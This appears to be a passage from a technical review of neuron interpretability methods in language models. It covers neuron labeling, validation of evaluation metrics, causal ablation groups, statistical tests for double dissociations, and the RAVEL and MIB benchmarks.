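Most methods give each neuron a single description, even if it responds to several unrelated things. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, argue that this leads to vague labels. In their system, a language model first describes everything that the strongly activating texts might have in common. It then splits this description into separate conditions, groups similar ones, and writes a label for each group. It revises each label several times, using the label's score as feedback.

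NeuronScope reports an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These figures do not necessarily contradict Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in a Qwen model have one main job, because the two counts measure different things. NeuronScope's count could be too high, since the method starts with a description that deliberately includes every plausible pattern, and two of a neuron's groups may be related uses of the same word.

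Revising the labels raised their scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. In Gemma's layer 18, for example, the average rose from 0.517 to 0.619. Both versions of the system in the main comparison split the descriptions, so the comparison shows that revision helps but doesn't show that several labels are better than one.

### Testing the tests

A label's score is useful only if it gets worse when the label does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

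| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron activates for pictures of pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision. The right label, "pet", has the highest overlap, which is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron divided by the number that do either.

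They turned this example into two tests. One removes half of a concept's correct examples at random, as if the label were too narrow, and the other adds wrong ones, as if it were too broad. A sound measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed, including overlap and correlation. Correlation failed when the researchers calculated it from top and random texts, as Bills and colleagues and Choi and colleagues did. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) similarly criticizes studies that ask people whether a label fits the strongest examples, because doing so measures only recall.

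The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" would predict a response to every "stop", yet its predictions could still correlate highly with the feature's actual responses. A taxonomy is especially prone to this error because its categories are broad. Labeling a neuron "person" when it responds only to presidents would be the same mistake.

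An even simpler check is to see how accurately one can score without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, did this for fuzzing, a popular method in which a language model sees texts with certain words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. In stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, the wrong examples had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the right ones 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks was 96.9 per cent accurate when given the number in the wrong examples in advance, and 90.5 per cent accurate without it. The language models that read the labels were 83.8 per cent accurate.

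Chen found a similar flaw in OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL. The files list the five most strongly activating texts first. On 400 neurons, a rule based only on this order had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

The labels can still contain information. The language models that scored the fuzzing tests did not seem to be counting marks. When Chen removed the clues by cutting the texts at random points, another model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen also did not show that published comparisons ranked the wrong labels higher. But a score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would score on the same texts.

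### Causal tests before labels

All these methods begin with what activates a neuron. Shilov and colleagues instead looked first for groups of neurons that affect Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, then had a language model describe the groups that passed causal tests.

For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron by

|activation × rate at which the log-probability of the top prediction changes with the activation|

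and recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict. An algorithm then divided this network of links into groups, or "communities", at six levels of detail. The researchers kept those with up to 128 neurons.

They tested the groups on almost as many new prompts. A group accounted for what a set of layers contributed to a prediction if it met three conditions:

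- Zeroing the group's neurons in those layers changed the prediction substantially.
- Zeroing the other neurons in those layers changed it very little.
- Zeroing both together changed it substantially, which ensures that the layers mattered in the first place.

All three zeroing tests spared a few neurons that influence predictions on many kinds of text.

At least one group passed for at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of the new prompts. A single group passed for four or more layers together on 8.7 per cent, and for twelve or more on 3.3 per cent. These are partial explanations, since the rest of the model was still working normally.

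As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.9 per cent of prompts and the real groups covered 9.9 per cent. So it matters which neurons are grouped together, though random groups still cover more prompts than one might expect. Perhaps a single influential neuron is enough to cover some prompts, whatever group it is in.

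The same run included groups of the most active neurons, chosen without considering their effect on the prediction. These covered only 2.5 to 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. This counts against labels based on activity alone, at least as a way to identify neurons that work together.

### What the groups do

Shilov and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to classify 5,281 groups from one level of detail, each of which had passed on at least ten new prompts. For each group, they gave it up to 100 of these prompts, with Llama's predictions before and after the group was zeroed.

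| Class | Example of what a group does | Share of groups (%) | Share of covered prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completes "each other" | 42.3 | 31.3 |
| Token suppression | Makes "fraction" less likely | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Formatting | Closes an HTML tag | 9.3 | 19.4 |
| Topic | Promotes words about football | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Sub-word completion | Finishes a word that begins with "arch" | 8.0 | 6.0 |
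| Retrieval and computation | Recalls who composed an opera | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Grammar | Chooses between "his" and "their" | 2.9 | 15.3 |
| Other | Has varied or unclear effects | 5.3 | 2.5 |

Most of the groups deal with particular words or phrases. The topic class is the closest to a category of meaning, but it accounts for only 3 per cent of the covered prompts. The groups covered 5.7 per cent of prompts at this level of detail, so topic groups account for less than 0.2 per cent of all prompts.

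The groups came from the model under study, but Shilov and colleagues wrote the taxonomy by hand before the classifier, also a language model, applied it. The table therefore can't show that the studied model's own organisation follows these eight divisions. It also can't show that the model lacks groups for agents, people, times or locations, because the classifier had no such labels to choose from. The classifier might have put a group for agents under grammar and one for Barack Obama under retrieval.

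The instructions also influenced the proportions. They limited the topic label to cases where hardly any other label fitted, so its 9.0 per cent share may be an underestimate. They also gave the frequencies of two of the rarer labels in a human review of 1,378 groups, and discouraged the classifier from using those labels much more often. Shilov and colleagues say that the taxonomy "only illustrates possible functions" and that its labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

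The groups may also look more separate than they are. At each level of detail, the algorithm put every neuron in at most one group, even if that neuron took part in several computations. The lack of overlap at any one level is therefore a result of the method.

The label for the "an" group, whose neurons can largely replace each other, has much better support because Shilov and colleagues checked it in both directions. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole group passed the tests, 99.7 per cent ended in the article "an". In the other direction, they chose 8,000 texts for their ablation test only because the texts ended in "an", and the ablation substantially changed most of the predictions. They could check this because it is easy to tell whether a text ends in "an". A group labelled "agents" would be harder to check, since people may disagree about whether the key is an agent in "The key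 opened the door".

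## What would a neuron taxonomy have to show?

Before testing a group of agent neurons, researchers should settle borderline cases, such as whether "the key" counts as an agent in "The key opened the door." If they decide after seeing which sentences the neurons affect, they can classify these cases in whichever way supports the label. They should also check that two people working separately classify the sentences the same way.

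### A procedure and the errors it prevents

1. Choose the neurons with one set of sentences and test them with another that has different nouns and templates. Otherwise the neurons may respond only to particular words or to one sentence pattern.
2. Remove each category's neurons in turn, and measure the loss on every category each time. Researchers who measure only the loss on a set's own category can't tell specialised neurons from neurons that the model needs for everything.
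3. Match the categories for difficulty, word frequency and surface form. Otherwise any damage may harm the harder category more, and a neuron for the word "in" can pass as a location neuron.
4. Compare each set with random sets of the same size, from the same layers and with similar activity. Many neurons in an ordinary random set are nearly silent on the test items, so almost any set of active neurons will seem important beside it.
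5. Repeat the ablation with several replacement values and several doses. An effect that appears only with zeros may come from an abnormal activation, and one that appears at a single dose may depend on a threshold.
6. Add a sufficiency test, either by keeping the chosen neurons while ablating others in the same layers or by copying their activations into another sentence. Removal alone can miss neurons that have backups.
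7. List the rival labels and test items on which they predict different results. Otherwise the results show that two groups of items differ, but not which difference matters.

Difficulty is fairly easy to match, because researchers can measure the intact model's accuracy. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, average accuracy ranged only from 81 per cent for physical reasoning to 85 per cent for language.

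Surface form is harder to control for. "In the morning" and "in the garden" share a preposition, but "morning" and "garden" differ in frequency and spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* avoids that problem by using the same word in both conditions. For 53 words with two meanings, ablating the GPT-2 neurons selective for one meaning raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the same number of neurons that didn't distinguish the meanings changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17 on those two sets of sentences. This is half of a double dissociation, and the word itself can't explain the difference. Researchers could test semantic roles in a similar way with "The nurse woke the doctor" and "The doctor woke the nurse", which contain the same words.

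Even a well-matched random set doesn't rule out general damage. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares neurons linked to grammar with random neurons drawn five times. It reports that some broader ablations, which targeted the model's hidden states, harmed overall performance rather than grammar specifically. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends the stricter control of removing other parts of the model until its overall performance falls by the same amount. If that also lowers the model's score on agent items by 30 points, the neurons' supposed link to agents doesn't explain the drop.

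Shilov and colleagues ran the first kind of sufficiency test on the six "an" neurons. They ablated nearly all the other neurons in the same layers and found a median KL divergence of 0.053, well below their limit of 0.2 for a sufficient group.

Copying activations into another sentence can also give misleading results, because part of a vector can have a larger effect than the whole. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-0.5B with positive and negative film reviews. It used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping it between two inputs changes the answer. In the residual stream just before the output, swapping the whole vector has exactly the same effect as swapping the reviews, but swapping a single DAS direction had three times that effect.

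Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole vector. The rest of the vector must therefore have pushed the answer back by about twice the total effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole vector rather than to maximize the effect, most of the excess disappeared. A set of agent neurons could oppose the rest of its layer in the same way, so researchers should also report the effect of swapping the whole layer.

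Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, give a good example of testing a rival label. They found a part of the residual stream in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to carry the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. To test whether it carried the letter beside that answer instead, they swapped it between questions with lettered options and questions with numbered options. When the swapped part came from a numbered question, a lettered question took on the matching position in 92 to 96 per cent of pairs, which a code for letters can't explain. In the other direction, the swap worked in only 45 to 49 per cent of pairs, although the model answered 95 per cent of the numbered questions correctly. "Position" therefore seems a better label than "letter", but the model probably also uses something else when the options are numbered.

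### An example with three categories

Suppose researchers follow this procedure for agents, times and places. The table gives invented losses in percentage points of accuracy.

| Neurons removed | Agent items | Time items | Place items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Time | 4 | 25 | 7 |
| Place | 20 | 5 | 8 |

Agents and times show a clear double dissociation. Removing the agent neurons lowers scores by 30 points on agent items and 6 on time items, and removing the time neurons lowers scores by 25 points on time items and 4 on agent items.

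Agents and places do not show a double dissociation. Removing the "place" neurons lowers scores by 20 points on agent items and only 8 on place items, so "place" is probably the wrong name for them. Researchers who reported only how much removing each group lowered scores on its own category (30, 25 and 8 points) would have missed this.

These two sets do pass a weaker test, since each category's items lose more without that category's neurons than without the other's (30 against 20 for agent items, 8 against 5 for place items). But choosing the top neurons for each category can guarantee this pattern by itself, so passing the test adds little evidence.

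The results don't settle whether times and places doubly dissociate. Removing the time neurons clearly harms time items more than place items (25 points against 7), but the other half of the dissociation depends on a 3-point difference in the bottom row, where removing the place neurons lowers place items by 8 points and time items by 5. The crossover is even less certain, because place items lose 8 points without the place neurons and 7 without the time neurons.

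The place column is suspicious as a whole, since no ablation lowers its scores by more than 8 points. Perhaps the intact model already got most place items wrong, or perhaps it has more redundant neurons for places. The researchers could test the first explanation by checking the intact model's accuracy on place items, and the second by ablating larger sets of neurons.

### How large does a difference have to be?

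Suppose there are 400 items of each kind. Removing the place neurons turns 32 place items and 20 time items from right to wrong, and no answers improve. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points. The 95 per cent interval for the 3-point difference therefore runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero. The researchers would need about 1,050 items of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

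This calculation assumes that the items are independent, but ten sentences built from one template are not. Researchers should resample those sentences as a group, much as Tanyel and Ayvaz resample each pair of inputs together with its reversed version.

The calculation also leaves out everything else that could vary, such as which sentences the researchers used to choose the neurons. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shows a simple way to include such variation. He scored the same sparse autoencoder five times with different random seeds. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores have to differ by at least

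2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

to be reliably different at the 95 per cent level. If each loss in the example varied by 1 point between repeats, the 3-point difference would fall short of the 3.9 points required.

Researchers often test a double dissociation as an interaction, which adds its two halves together. For agents and times, this gives

(30 − 6) + (25 − 4) = 45

They can redraw the items at random 10,000 times, recalculate this sum each time, and check whether the middle 95 per cent of the results excludes zero. But the sum for agents and places is also positive:

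(30 − 5) + (8 − 20) = 13

A positive interaction therefore doesn't establish a double dissociation, as with the pooled test for Chinese and English neurons. Researchers should test each half separately. If they accept a pair only when both halves pass at the 5 per cent level, the false-positive rate for that pair is at most 5 per cent.

Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria serve a similar purpose for two single patients, but a taxonomy involves many more comparisons. Three categories form 3 pairs, and eight form 28 (8 × 7 / 2). If each pair had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among the 28 would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76 per cent.

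Holm's method corrects for testing many pairs. Researchers rank the 28 pairs by *p*-value and require the smallest to be below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the three-category example, a one-sided test of the 3-point difference for times and places gives a *p*-value of about 0.04, which would pass on its own. But agents and times rank first, so times and places need a *p*-value below 0.05/2, or 0.025, and fail.

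*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) reports 300 double-dissociation tests on features of language processing, such as sentence boundaries and how unexpected a word is. Only one test passed. One pass would be expected by chance even if the false-positive rate were only 1 in 300, and the paper doesn't treat it as sufficient evidence.

The experiment also has to be repeated in other models, because adding more items can't show whether the result holds there. Han and colleagues compared the cross-ablation matrices of six models using a rank correlation, where 1 means the effects rank in the same order in two models and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.59. A similar figure for agents, times and places would make it unlikely that the categories arose by chance in one training run.

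### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest existing test of this kind for categories of meaning. Its dataset contains questions about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, it includes questions about the country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude of each of 3,552 cities.

Suppose researchers think they have found the part of a model that holds a city's continent. They run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but set that part to the value it has when the input is "Tokyo is a large city". If they are right, the output should be "Asia". With the same change, the output for "People in Paris speak" should still be "French".

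The Cause score is the share of continent questions on which the answer changes as intended. The Iso score is the share of questions about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An intervention that did nothing would score 1 on Iso and near 0 on Cause, averaging about 50 per cent, so a score around 50 per cent is not evidence that an intervention worked.

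Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, with one split that held out entities and another that held out question templates. On the held-out entities, sparse autoencoder features scored 48.6 per cent and selected "neurons" scored 52.2. DAS scored 56.5, or 60.1 when it was also trained to leave other attributes unchanged. The "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, not hidden units of a feed-forward block, so these scores don't directly show how well feed-forward neurons would score.

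Huang and colleagues also measured how changing each attribute of a city affected the others, which gives a matrix much like the one for agents, times and places. In one case, changing the supposed continent part also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. The better training separated continent from language, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that those attributes are linked in the model itself and that the failures don't come only from a poor method.

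### Do learned features do better than neurons?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included three of RAVEL's city attributes in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark keeps some test questions private for most tasks, so that nobody can tune a method to them. One part compares circuits, and another compares ways of finding where a model holds a particular piece of information.

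The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes after a swap in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The last row comes from a competition on the same benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Part swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Position of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 62 | 53 | 57 | 68 |
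| Learned features | 72 | 57 | 57 | 65 |
| Single entries ("neurons") | 80 | 59 | 64 | 73 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 | 91 |
| Non-linear version of DAS | 89 | 78 | 79 | 94 |

The answers to half the questions about a city should change and the other half should not, so doing nothing would again score about 50 in the first three columns. Muratore and Mathis report that swapping random directions scores 33 in the last column.

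The single entries did better than learned features in every column, but worse than DAS, which can combine entries in any proportion. For a city's country, though, the single entries scored 59, not far above the 50 for doing nothing.

In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis still used these figures as the published baselines for neurons and learned features. Their method matched DAS's score of 91 on the position of the answer but did worse than DAS on the city attributes.

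The higher scores in the last row should be read with some caution. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method may learn to produce the right answers itself instead of finding information that the model uses. This is less of a concern with simple neurons, since researchers only choose which ones to swap, although they can still choose badly.

Learned features also do not clearly outperform the random control. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B but fixed important parts of them at random values. On another version of the RAVEL test, these autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Perhaps a set of 73,728 features is large enough to contain a useful combination even when many of the features are close to random.

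In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reported 0.717 for learned features in the same model, with a standard deviation of 0.009 between autoencoders trained from different random seeds. When Chanin scored a single autoencoder repeatedly, the standard deviation was 0.001. The gap between 0.73 and 0.72 is about as large as the variation between training runs. Repeating a measurement on one trained system can make such a small difference look much more reliable than it is.

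Neither benchmark covers the whole procedure. Swapping values tests whether a part of the model carries information that can change the answer, but not whether the model fails without that part. The benchmarks also don't include semantic roles, but their questions about several attributes of the same city are a good template for testing agents, times and places in the same event.

### Is this standard too strict?

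One objection is that a model with overlapping codes would fail such a test however well organised it was. If many neurons contribute to several categories, ablating the agent neurons will always impair the model's handling of times and places to some extent. Requiring zeros outside the diagonal would then reject a useful taxonomy just because its categories aren't perfectly separate.

This is a fair objection to demanding zeros, but researchers can test a weaker claim. They might predict that removing each set will impair performance on its own category at least twice as much as on any other. In the example, the agent neurons pass with a ratio of 5 (30 to 6) and the time neurons pass with a ratio of 3.6 (25 to 7), but the place neurons fail with a ratio of 0.4 (8 to 20). This result is meaningful even if the agent and time neurons aren't exclusive to their categories.

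The researchers can also test whether overlap explains the failure. Removing the place neurons may harm agent items only because many of those neurons also belong to the agent set. If so, removing only the place neurons outside the agent set should lower scores on agent items by much less than 20 points, while still harming place items. If agent items still lose nearly 20 points, shared membership is not the reason, and the place label looks less justified than before.

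A graded claim such as "these neurons are somewhat more important for agents" can be too loose, because almost any matrix is compatible with it. Researchers should therefore state the ratio they expect before they run the test, and check how often arbitrary groups of sentences reach it.
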